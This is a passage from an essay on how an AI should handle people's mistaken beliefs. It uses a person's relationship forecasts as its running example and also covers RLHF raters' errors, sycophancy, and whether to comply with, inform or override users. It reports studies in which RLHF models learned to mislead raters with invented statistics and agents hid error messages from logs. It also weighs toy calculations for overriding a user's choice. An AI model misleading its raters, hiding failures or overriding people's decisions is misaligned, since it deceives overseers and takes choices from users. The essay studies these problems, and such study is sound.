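Even strong evidence that people make this error on average wouldn't show that H is making it. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015), an earlier version of the German study, plotted the individual errors. After every event, some people were more satisfied than they had predicted and others less.

Suppose newlyweds overestimate their future satisfaction by 0.134 points on average, and their individual errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure). About 54% would then be too optimistic and 46% too pessimistic. An AI that told every newlywed to expect less would tend to make the pessimists' predictions less accurate.

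The break-up study shows the same problem with real people. An AI that corrected only for the average error would lower a student's predicted distress of 5 to about 4.2. This would make the forecast worse for students who went on to end the relationship themselves, because their predictions were already about right. For a student whose partner left, 4.2 would still be too high, and about 3.1 would be closer. To choose the right correction, the AI would need information about which partner was going to end the relationship.

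People's own forecasts also contain a lot of information that an average doesn't. Students who predicted more distress than others tended to feel more. The correlation between predicted and actual distress was about 0.6 at the break-up and two weeks later, but fell to about 0.3 at six and ten weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant. So an AI would do better to start from H's forecast and adjust it than to replace it with a figure for people in general. It has the most room to improve on H's forecasts about the more distant future.

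A better memory could give an AI an advantage over H. Odermatt and Stutzer explain that people learn little from their past forecasts because they remember feelings badly. They mainly recall the most intense moment and the last one, and fill in the rest from the same general ideas that misled them before. If H wrote to the AI throughout two earlier relationships, the AI could compare what H hoped for at the time with how H felt a year later. This would be evidence about H, but not about the new partner. Experience itself may help a little. Among 1,769 people in the first year of a marriage, the 173 who had been married before made a smaller forecasting error, but the difference could easily be chance.

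Nobody has a record of how H feels after a year with this partner. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that this lack of data limits what any AI can do. Courts use AI to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, which is possible because there are records of earlier prisoners and what they did after release. An AI can similarly estimate how much someone will value an outcome, but only if the relevant data exist, and often they don't. Villiger assumes an AI without biases that draws the right conclusions from whatever data it has, so a more capable model wouldn't remove the limit. He concludes that AI can't make a rational decision possible at all when the choice would change the person.

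Villiger's conclusion seems too strong in H's case. He allows that people can choose rationally with approximate and partly mistaken beliefs, and an AI may only need a rough answer. If the partner is about to move abroad permanently and H hates living apart, the AI doesn't need to know what it would feel like to be with this person. Villiger's argument does apply when the AI knows nothing so definite and is relying on general impressions of the two people.

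We would also need to check the AI's forecasts. It should record them before the relationship begins, because people who know that a couple broke up think the break-up was more likely all along. The AI should not be able to make its forecasts more accurate by changing H. Villiger describes how a film service could improve its predictions by showing people the same type of film until they like it, since people tend to grow fond of what they see often. A dating service could likewise make its forecast come true by repeatedly suggesting one person, and an AI that predicted an unhappy relationship might well cause one by repeatedly mentioning the partner's faults.

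### Was happiness the reason?

Even if the AI established that the relationship would make H no happier, this would undermine H's wish only to the extent that H wanted the relationship in order to be happy.

The German newlyweds expected to be only 0.2 points more satisfied in five years than they had been well before the wedding. That gain was probably not their whole reason for marrying. They may have wanted the larger gain of the first year, or thought that staying single would make them less satisfied over time. They may also have wanted children, a shared home or the marriage itself. The survey answers don't distinguish between these reasons, but most of them would remain if an AI showed only that the forecast about satisfaction was wrong.

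Break-ups are just as hard to interpret. The 14 students who ended their relationships had predicted their distress fairly accurately two weeks earlier. They may have cared about something other than their feelings, or they may have expected to feel even worse if they stayed. To find out whether someone is choosing for happiness, we need their forecast for both options, and the study asked only about the break-up.

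An AI could make the opposite mistake about people who stay. Tomlinson and colleagues note that people often remain in unsatisfying or even abusive relationships because they see no good alternative. An AI that watched someone stay with a partner who made them unhappy might infer that they care little about happiness, when they may care about it a great deal but believe that being alone would be worse. People seem to overestimate the pain of a break-up, so that belief could well be false, and the AI would have mistaken it for a preference.

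The AI could ask H to predict how happy life would be with the relationship and with the alternative, and then compare the answers with what H wants to do. If H predicts 7 out of 10 with the relationship and 6 without it, and wants the relationship, H may want it for the happiness or for many other reasons that favour the same choice. The comparison is more informative when the predictions conflict with what H wants. If H predicts 6 with the relationship and 7 without it and still wants it, then H has some other reason or is acting on impulse. In either case, telling H that the relationship won't bring happiness would not correct a false belief, because H already doesn't expect it to.

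People may also adjust their forecasts to justify what they have already decided, so the AI should ask for H's forecast before H decides. It could then tell H what it knows about the partner and ask again. If H's forecast for the relationship fell from 7 to 5 and H still wanted it, something other than happiness would have to make up for the difference.

H might also have a reason that doesn't depend on any forecast. Villiger discusses hard choices, in which neither option is better but the two aren't exactly equal. He thinks a person can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to pursue it. If H has made such a commitment to this partner, a lower forecast doesn't cancel it.

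Research on affective forecasting is about people's own feelings, so the AI would need separate evidence about whether a relationship would make others respect H. That depends on how those people think and behave, which the AI might find easier to check, for example by learning what H's friends think of people who are and aren't in relationships.

### What the AI could conclude about H

Based on research on people in general, an AI could justifiably believe that H's initial excitement will fade, perhaps more than H expects. It could also suspect that H, if very much in love, is exaggerating how bad losing this person would be. But it couldn't conclude that the relationship will fail to make H happier.

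On our earlier figures, H thinks the relationship would raise the chance of happiness by 0.5. If it has no effect on respect, it needs to raise that chance by only 0.1, a fifth of what H expects, to be better than the alternative. The German newlyweds got about a third of the improvement they predicted. If H also got a third, the increase would be about 0.17, and the relationship would still be the better choice. The comparison is crude because satisfaction scores aren't probabilities.

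An AI would therefore need evidence about this couple, and a feeling that the two seem badly matched would not be enough. Facts about the partner's plans, how the partner has treated other people, and what H has enjoyed or hated in the past could justify more confidence than an average does.

How confident the AI must be depends on what is at stake for H. Suppose the AI thinks the relationship will either increase H's happiness by 0.5, as H expects, or make no difference. If the AI is 70% sure that it will make no difference, the expected increase is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is still more than the 0.1 from the alternative. The AI would have to be more than 80% sure for the alternative to have the higher expected increase.

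## What does an AI learn from people who are mistaken when they rate it?

An AI could have a sound forecast about H's relationship and still tell H something more pleasant, because developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. But raters have false beliefs too, and these affect what the model learns.

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A program called a reward model learns to predict their choices and gives every answer a score. The developer then adjusts the AI until its answers score highly.

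The usual mathematical model of raters, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, applies the choice rule from inverse planning to a pair of answers, A and B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[G(A) − G(B)]))

Here G is how good an answer is and β is how reliably the rater picks the better one. With enough choices, a developer can infer the difference in G between two answers. However, raters can only go by how good an answer seems to them.

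Suppose Priya is comparing two answers to a medical question. She cares only about correctness, and a correct answer is worth 10 to her. One answer is correct but full of caveats. The other is wrong but confident, and cites a statistic that doesn't exist. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Cautious answer | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Yes | No |
| Priya's estimate of the chance that it is correct | 0.6 | 0.9 |
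| Value as it seems to her | 6 | 9 |
| Value if she knew the facts | 10 | 0 |

If β is 1, Priya picks the confident answer about 95% of the time. A reward model that learns from her choices will score it 3 points above the cautious one, and training will push the AI towards confident answers with invented statistics. Somebody who didn't care about correctness but liked statistics could make the same choices, so the reward model can't distinguish a false belief from a preference. Hiring more raters would average out their random errors, but not a mistake that most of them share.

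### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks with answer keys. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on ratings of similar arguments and another based on users' general preferences between chatbots.

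Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and source of the scores | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
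| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval was a mistake. For example, one model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic figures, and a rater cited those figures as a reason to agree. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because raters mostly wrote simple tests. Some of the programs were wrong but passed every test that a rater tried. They were also harder to read, so raters relied more on those tests.

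The raters spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF than before, so they hadn't become careless. But they had a time limit, and more time might have helped them. The models were also much weaker than today's. A more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes, but it may also defend the rest better, so we can't infer from these figures how often current assistants mislead people.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

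Wen and colleagues' raters could see the whole answer, but people who rate an AI agent may see only a summary of its work. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the rater reads. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. When the log is blank, a trusting rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 0.1, and a suspicious rater puts it at 0.9.

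| What the agent does | True value | Value to the trusting rater | Value to the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

The trusting rater's feedback would train the agent to hide errors. The 2.75 is the average of two equally likely outcomes, a success worth 6 and a blank log that seems to be worth −0.5. Both raters dislike hidden errors and differ only in how likely they think it is that the agent has hidden one.

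Suspicious raters avoid this problem, but if they assume the worst whenever the log leaves something out, an agent can improve its ratings by filling the log with details they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour with their supervisor proving that they worked last week, leaving no time to plan the next week.

They call the first problem deceptive inflation: the agent raises its ratings by increasing how much people overestimate its work. They call the second overjustification: the agent reduces how much people underestimate its work, but does the work less well as a result. They proved that if the highest-rated agent does worse work than the best agent but is rated higher, it must show at least one of these problems compared with the best agent. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, but it doesn't require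 the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

### When the rater is wrong about what the AI can do

A rater can also see everything that happened and still be wrong about what the AI would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater watches a clip in which the car drives safely along the cliff, and prefers that route because it saves time. If the car learns to take the cliff road but can't drive it reliably, it may go over the edge. The rater overestimated how well the car drives and never wanted to trade safety for speed.

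Their theory assumes that people judge an action by imagining what the agent would do afterwards. The ideal belief for a rater is one that leads to the best agent that training can produce from the available comparisons. In their main theorem, a rater's estimate of the value of one action in one situation differs from the ideal estimate by δ. The trained agent's expected total reward then falls short of the best achievable by no more than:

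δ / (1 − γ)

Here, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. If γ is 0.9 and the rater is wrong by 2, the loss is at most 20. The loss may be zero, because an error that doesn't change which action the rater prefers doesn't change the training. If the rater makes several errors, the largest one determines the limit.

The theorem covers raters who never make careless errors, clips that show a single action, and agents that learn each situation separately. Language models generalise from one situation to another, so one mistaken rating could affect their behaviour in many situations.

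Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations in which an agent crossed a grid towards a goal while avoiding cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and simulated raters made assumptions about how often it did so. The table shows the trained agent's average score.

| How often the agent really moved at random | Raters assumed it never did | Raters assumed the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.92 | 7.92 |
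| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Raters with accurate beliefs trained the best agent at three of the four rates of random movement, though at 30% the margins of error overlapped. The exception was 10%, where raters who overestimated the agent trained a better one than raters who were right about it. When the agent never moved at random but raters assumed that it did so 30% of the time, its score fell from 7.92 to 1.71.

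To find out whether real people's beliefs affect their ratings, the researchers showed one group a video of a car driving well and another group a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed the answers of 138, 46 in each group, after removing those who failed attention checks and balancing the groups. They used only the answers that people said they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

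The researchers also asked the two groups that had watched a video what skills the car still needed. GPT-4 scored the replies for how safe they made the car sound, and gave lower scores to those from people who had seen the crash. This suggests the video changed their beliefs about the car, but they may just have been describing what they had watched. A crash could also make someone value caution more in general, which would be a change in preference. To separate changes in belief from changes in preference, the researchers could have asked people to rate another car they knew drove perfectly.

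Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the AI does now, including its failures. A developer could also choose misleading examples to get the ratings they want, which the researchers count as manipulation.

### Can developers correct ratings for false beliefs?

A developer who knew what Priya believed could still learn what she wants. Her choices favour the confident answer by 3 points, and she thinks that answer is more likely to be correct by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If she cares only about correctness, it must be worth 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 points to her. The developer can then give those 10 points to the answer that is actually correct.

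*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory. One of its examples comes from an early RLHF experiment with a simulated robot hand. Raters watched videos and sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave the robot good ratings for doing the wrong thing. If the developers had known what the raters thought they saw, they could have treated those ratings as evidence that people wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

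The theory describes behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. If w is how much the rater likes a feature, b is how strongly they believe it is present and a is how strongly it really is present, then:

Rating = b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + bₙwₙ

True value = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Suppose a rater gives 5 to a clip in which they think the hand grasps the ball, and −3 to one in which they think it grasps the ball and breaks a glass. Grasping the ball must be worth 5 to the rater and breaking the glass −8, even if the hand never touched the ball in either clip. But if the rater never thinks the glass has broken, perhaps because it is always out of view, we can't learn from their ratings how much they would mind.

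The method therefore needs raters' beliefs to be varied enough. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the true values if the features of everything the AI could do can be produced by scaling, adding and subtracting the features that raters believe they saw. Raters can be wrong about every clip as long as their beliefs meet this condition. The developer must also know which features matter to raters, what raters believed about each clip, and which features were really there.

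Lang and colleagues had already tested a simpler version in four simulated cases about installing software, where they knew the raters' beliefs exactly. Standard RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all four, and accounting for the beliefs corrected it in three. They attributed one of these three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't determine what the raters wanted. They also proved that when the ratings do determine this, a small enough error in modelling the raters' beliefs causes only a small error in inferring their values.

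Real people's beliefs are much harder to know. Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal representation of what happened, provided a simple rule can translate it into the features people care about. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. A developer could also ask raters what they think happened and how sure they are, although they may misreport their beliefs.

The choice of features matters as well. Lang and Forré point out that a theory with "goodness" as its only feature could fit any set of ratings, but a developer would already have to know how good everything is to use it. A milder version of this problem could arise if a developer disliked some ratings and assumed they came from a false belief. The method would then replace the raters' preferences with the developer's own.

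### When the user is the rater

Ordinary users also rate answers, often with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use these ratings for training. Suppose H asks about the relationship and gets two answers, one saying it sounds wonderful and the other giving reasons for doubt. H already expects to be happy, so the first answer will probably seem more accurate as well as more pleasant. If H and many others rate such answers highly, the AI learns to agree with users when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

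*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites research from 2023 and 2024 which found that models trained for approval do learn this. It argues that people reward agreement more reliably than correction, especially when a correction threatens their identity, status or existing beliefs. A warning about a partner could threaten all three.

Sycophancy can also make the original mistake worse. Kazeev and Phan note that repetition makes false claims feel truer, so if the AI keeps agreeing with H, H may become more confident and then rate disagreement even lower. The consequences are more serious when the AI can act as well as talk, because an agent that agrees with a bad business plan may also carry it out.

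A thumbs-up for agreement doesn't always come from a false belief. H might know that the relationship is risky and want encouragement anyway. The developer sees the same rating either way, but giving H the facts would correct a mistake in the first case and ignore a request in the second.

Language models don't always defer to users. Those that Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested tended to correct false beliefs about facts. But those questions had definite answers, and the users had little at stake. An assistant may be more likely to agree with H, because nobody can look up whether H will be happy.

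### Should accuracy depend on what people prefer?

Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should make factual accuracy a goal of its own. Accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness make up what they call a floor, the standards an AI should meet whatever people prefer. The AI could still adapt to people's tastes and values within those limits.

People say they want accurate AIs, but they tend to reward answers that fit what they already believe, and many of those beliefs are wrong. For example, people in rich countries typically underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated. If an AI learned about vaccination from these people's ratings, it could learn their mistake. Kazeev and Phan therefore want developers to score an AI's factual claims against evidence and its forecasts against what happens.

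Wen and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they rewarded models for matching the answer key rather than for seeming right, correctness improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. But they could do this only because the tasks had answer keys.

An alternative is to ask raters, "what would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?" Kazeev and Phan call this a real but partial improvement on ordinary ratings. People's existing beliefs can distort their answers, and the method still makes accuracy depend on what people prefer. The first problem is serious for H, who may be too sure of the relationship to imagine it failing. The second matters less if the AI uses the question only to find out what H wants. H can say whether the relationship would still be worth having without the happiness, and the AI can use evidence to estimate how likely the happiness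 is.

Kazeev and Phan also want developers to judge advice by its results. They recognise that this could reward lying, because people who overestimate their chances sometimes try harder and do better. In our earlier example, H's confidence helped the relationship to last. The only accurate forecast was a 0.5 chance of success, but an AI rewarded only for lasting relationships would tell H that success was certain, because this would raise the real chance to 0.75. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this lie whatever its benefits, because they treat honesty as a limit on what the AI may do.

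Critics object that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are values of a particular culture, so a developer who imposes them is still choosing whose values count. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of these standards comes from some tradition, but they reply that each standard can be checked against something other than popularity. For example, accuracy can be checked against the facts and competence against results.

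This is a good reply when the facts are clear, since the diamond is in box B whatever anyone's culture says. But an AI also has to decide which facts to mention and which results count as success, and evidence alone can't settle those choices. Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal determines what counts as success. But if H's stated goal is to be with this person, the developer can't judge the advice by H's happiness without already knowing that happiness was the reason for the goal.

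## Should the AI comply, inform the person or act on the corrected preference?

An AI that finds out H is wrong about the relationship still has to decide whether to help H anyway, tell H what it knows, or work against the relationship because H wouldn't want it if H knew the facts.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill described an official who sees a man about to cross a bridge the official knows is unsafe, and has no time to warn him. Mill thought the official could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. This is the standard example of soft paternalism, which allows interference with a choice only when the person is misinformed or the choice is not voluntary. A soft paternalist would let the man cross if he knew the bridge was unsafe and still wanted to cross.

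Mill's official is certain of the danger and can't warn the man, and hardly anyone wants to fall into a river. An AI advising H usually has time to talk, is rarely certain, and can't rule out that H wants the relationship for reasons other than happiness. Mill added that if the danger were uncertain, only the man could judge whether crossing was worth the risk, so the official should warn him and let him cross. The same reasoning supports telling H about the problem but not preventing the relationship.

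Mill made exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for people too excited or absorbed to think properly. If the last exception covered someone very much in love, it would let an AI take over many of the decisions that people care about most, because few people marry, emigrate or have children in a detached mood.

### Six ways to help Fred

Fred, who asks for box A when the diamond is in box B, is easier to help than H, but even he presents his helper with a choice. Yudkowsky lists six things the helper could do:

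- advise Fred to ask for box B
- open both boxes and let him look
- hand him box B
- destroy box A with a flamethrower
- quietly move the diamond into box A
- let him make the mistake, so that he chooses more carefully next time

Advising Fred and opening the boxes both leave the decision to him. Opening them is better because he can see for himself what is inside. Handing him box B gets him the diamond but ignores his request, and destroying box A takes the choice away. Letting him learn from the mistake is reasonable if he can afford to lose a diamond, but not if the mistake is crossing an unsafe bridge.

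If the helper moves the diamond, Fred gets both the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted. The equivalent for H would be to make the relationship better. Suppose H and the partner would be unhappy mainly because their working hours never overlap. An AI that helped them change their hours could make H's belief true instead of correcting it. This might be the best help available, if the AI does it openly. Secretly coaching the partner to behave as H expects would manipulate both of them.

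Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because he thought people are too unreliable at working out what others would want and too inclined to interfere in their lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky allowed exceptions, such as parents helping their children.

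Yudkowsky didn't think the same rule was enough for a very powerful AI. Suppose Fred has a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, but grants it once Fred tells it to stop arguing and obey. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between killing Fred with such a genie and shooting him. The genie could refuse the wish without taking over Fred's life. An AI could also refuse to help H empty a joint savings account for a partner the AI suspects of fraud, while leaving H free to go to the bank.

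Armstrong's AI would not only refuse but also push a deluded H away from the relationship. "Push" could mean anything from a frank conversation to hiding the partner's messages. If H cares about making their own decisions, Armstrong's procedure should count that among H's preferences, which would give the AI a reason to be gentle. Someone who cared less about this would have less protection. The example also assumes that H is deluded, whereas an actual AI would have only an estimate of how likely that is.

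### How sure does the AI need to be?

Suppose the AI gives probability q to H's belief being false. If the belief is true, the relationship is the right option for H, and if it is false, the alternative is. The right option is worth 10 to H and the wrong one 0. (These numbers are all invented.)

Overriding H subtracts a further 3 from the expected value, for the resentment and the loss of control. Informing H subtracts 1, for the time and discomfort. Informing H corrects a false belief half the time and never changes a true one. H therefore ends up with the right option if the belief was true, which has probability 1 − q, or if the AI corrected it, which has probability 0.5q. The expected value of informing is 10(1 − q) + 10(0.5q) − 1, or 9 − 5q.

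| What the AI does | Expected value | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 10 − 10q | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Informs H | 9 − 5q | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Overrides H | 10q − 3 | −2 | 2 | 6 |

Complying is best when q is below 0.2, informing is best between 0.2 and 0.8, and overriding is best above 0.8. If the penalty for overriding is 6 instead of 3, informing is better than overriding at every q below 1. The penalty depends on how much H minds losing control, which is another preference the AI would have to infer.

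The best choice also depends on how well the warning works. If it corrected more than 80% of mistaken people, overriding would never be best, even if the AI were certain the person was mistaken. If there is no time for a warning, as on Mill's bridge, the AI can only comply or override, and overriding becomes the better choice at a confidence of 0.65 instead of 0.8.

Higher stakes lower that threshold further. If crossing an unsafe bridge is worth −100 instead of 0, and the official can't warn the man, pulling him back has the higher expected value whenever q is above about 0.11. Mill required much more certainty. A threshold this low is plausible for someone who doesn't know the bridge might collapse, but not for stopping a mountaineer, since mountaineers usually know the risk and have decided to take it.

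When there is time, the AI can also warn H first and override only if H persists. At q = 0.9 this is worth 6.35, compared with 6 for overriding at once. On these numbers, overriding without a warning is never the best option if a warning is possible.

H's response to the warning is evidence of whether H was right. In this example, people who were right always keep their view, while half of those who were mistaken change theirs. If the AI starts with a q of 0.7 and H still wants the relationship after hearing the evidence, the AI should lower q to 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.54. Complying is then worth 4.6 and overriding 2.4, so the AI should help. This gives Yudkowsky's rule about friends some support that doesn't depend on respect for Fred's independence. But it applies only if H considered the evidence. If H refused to listen, the AI would have learned nothing about whether H was right.

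### When should a robot disobey an order?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), an early mathematical study of this problem, models a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot's only options are to obey the order or not. It doesn't know what the person wants, so it estimates this from all the orders so far and then chooses an action.

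Suppose tea is worth 10 to someone and coffee is worth nothing, but they press the coffee button by mistake 20% of the time. A robot that always obeys earns them 8 on average. A robot that has learned their taste always brings tea and earns them 10, but it disobeys one order in five. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that always obeying is best only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes a person makes, the more they eventually gain from a robot that sometimes disobeys. The gain also takes longer to arrive, because the robot learns less from each order about what they want.

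These results assume that the robot has an accurate model of the person. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant things made the robot more obedient than it should have been, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

An AI advising H could easily have an incomplete model of what H wants. Suppose H wants to live near a sick parent, and the new partner lives in the parent's town. An AI that knew only about H's wishes for happiness and respect would conclude that H was pursuing an unpromising relationship by mistake, because its model left out H's wish to live near the parent.

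Milli and colleagues suggested a way for a robot to notice such gaps. It obeys a person's first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if it had inferred the person's wishes from that order alone. With the inference method they recommended, this action should almost always match the order. If it often doesn't, the robot's model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when its model was incomplete, and just as well when it wasn't. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that in the meantime designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

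However, the people in this model make random mistakes. Somebody who presses the wrong button by accident will usually press the right one next time, so the robot can learn what they want from the overall pattern. But Fred will ask for box A every time until he learns that the diamond isn't there, so a robot that treats his mistakes as random would become more and more confident that he likes box A. The robot in the model also can't explain its reasons or ask for the person's, so the study doesn't cover the option that Mill and Yudkowsky both preferred.

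*When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark on robots that refuse orders, draws on Milli and colleagues' work and on research about people who trust robots too much during emergency evacuations. Too much trust would weaken the evidence an AI gets from H's response to a warning, since H might give up a good relationship merely because the AI had doubts.

### What people do about someone else's mistake

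*Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on paternalism, with more than 14,000 American participants in total, that tested how people treat a stranger who is about to choose badly. The stranger could take 4 dollars or gamble on an equal chance of 10 dollars or nothing. They were mistaken about the odds and wanted to gamble, but would have taken the 4 dollars if they had known the real odds. The participants knew this. Some could tell the stranger the real odds, while others could override the stranger's choice and give them the 4 dollars.

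The table shows how many of the 8,004 participants in the first study intervened.

| Why the stranger was mistaken | Told the stranger the odds | Took the choice away |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger miscalculated | 85.9% | 33.5% |
| The stranger received wrong information | 87.5% | 30.0% |

Both interventions would leave the stranger with the same 4 dollars, so the gap of about 55 percentage points can't be due to the money. Many participants evidently wanted the stranger to be free to choose. Whether the mistake was the stranger's own fault made little difference, and Republicans behaved much like everyone else.

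In the second study, some participants had to choose for the stranger. About 70% chose the 4 dollars. The others chose the gamble, although they knew the stranger wouldn't want it with accurate information. They may have thought it was better value, since it pays 5 dollars on average. Bartling and colleagues estimated that 34.4% of people would inform the stranger but never restrict them, and that 35.4% would be willing to inform or restrict them. Another 17.5% would do neither, because their own idea of what was good for the stranger differed from the stranger's.

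This supports informing people, but in an unusually easy case. The participants knew for certain that the stranger was mistaken and that telling the stranger the odds would correct the mistake. Under those conditions, informing would be worth 9 in our calculation and overriding 7. The study doesn't show what participants would have done if the stranger had heard the odds and still misunderstood them. It also shows what people are willing to do to a stranger, which may differ from what they would accept from an AI.

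People restrict others' choices even when there is no clear mistake to correct. In an experiment reported in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), 303 participants at a laboratory in Cologne decided which of three payments another person could choose from. One set of options was 15 euros in six months; 2 euros now and 12 in six months; or 4 euros now and 2 in six months. Participants often stopped the other person from choosing impatiently, although they could instead have written a message to that person or marked an option as one they advised against.

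On average, they removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient option 5.1% of the time. Only 38.3% never removed an option. When they did, they usually said this was better for the other person. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

The participants seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, not only of the temptation of immediate money. When Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment by a week, the participants removed options about as often as before.

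More patient participants also imposed more patience on others. They wrongly assumed that other people would choose much as they did, so they misjudged how often their restrictions would stop someone from getting what that person wanted. They did take some account of the other person's view, because they were stricter with people who called themselves impatient and regretted it than with people who were impatient and happy about it.

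Someone who takes 4 euros now and 2 later may need the money today, or may just prefer to have more of it sooner. Neither reason involves a false belief, but many participants treated the choice as something to correct. An AI could do the same if the people who trained it valued patience, or caution about relationships. One safeguard is to make the AI state which fact H is wrong about, and give the evidence, before it considers whether H's choice is wise. If it can say only that H is being rash, it has found a difference in taste rather than a false belief.

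### A rule against making beliefs worse

*Constructive Alignment* includes a rule, called epistemic integrity, that an AI should not, on average, add to the errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. The rule applies to factual errors, not moral disagreements, so it wouldn't permit an AI to "correct" Leah's view that gambling is wrong. The paper recommends applying the rule cautiously where reliable evidence is scarce, and says an AI may help reduce errors where the evidence is good.

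In our example, H puts the chance of being happy in the relationship at 0.8 when it is really 0.25, a squared error of about 0.30. If a sycophantic AI agreed with H and raised H's estimate to 0.9, the error would increase to about 0.42, which the rule forbids.

But the rule would allow an AI to frighten H. If a string of horror stories reduced H's estimate from 0.8 to 0.05, the error would fall to 0.04, because 0.05 is closer to the truth than 0.8. Yet H would be much too pessimistic and might turn down a relationship worth having. To prevent this, a designer would have to require the AI to aim for the most accurate estimate it can give, not just any improvement.

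The rule is better at catching true statements that mislead. Suppose an AI tells H that the partner has been divorced twice, and H wrongly concludes that the partner was unfaithful. The statement may have improved H's estimate of how long the relationship will last, but the rule applies to each belief separately, so that improvement can't offset the new error. The AI would have to predict the wrong conclusion and explain what really happened.

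The framework also limits how far and how fast a system may change people's preferences. It compares how a person's preferences would develop with the system to how they would develop under a baseline. The baseline might be very little intervention or, for an educational system, what a human tutor would do. Both the total difference over time and the difference at any one moment must stay below set limits.

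A limit on rapid changes to a person's preferences could conflict with correcting false beliefs. If H learns that the partner is already married, H's wish for the relationship may quickly disappear. A system that counted this as a rapid change in preferences might have to break the news slowly, or keep quiet while H signed a lease with the partner. It could avoid this by counting only changes in underlying preferences, but it would first have to know which of H's preferences were underlying.

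*Constructive Alignment* says a system should try to keep someone's options open when it is unsure what they want. For H, this might mean suggesting that the couple rent a place together for three months before H sells a flat. Suppose the trial lets H leave with a value of 6 instead of 0 if the relationship turns out to be wrong, but subtracts 1 whether or not it does. The trial is then worth 9 − 4q, which is more than informing H at any q above zero. It also lets H find out what living with the partner is like, which no forecast can fully convey.

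The framework is a proposal that its authors haven't tested. An AI following it would have to estimate H's beliefs, H's preferences and the truth, and could be wrong about all three.

### When informing becomes persuasion

Our calculation assumed that a person who was right would stay right after hearing from the AI. This is true if the AI opens the boxes and lets Fred look, but it may not be if the AI is good at changing people's minds.

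Suppose a persuasive AI corrects 90% of mistaken people, but also talks 60% of the people who were right out of their view. At q = 0.5, its advice is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 5.5. The less persuasive AI in our calculation, which corrects only half of mistaken people and misleads nobody, achieves 6.5. If an AI could persuade everyone, its advice would be worth 10q − 1. This is the same as the value of overriding people, but with a smaller penalty, because people would always do what the AI advised without feeling overruled.

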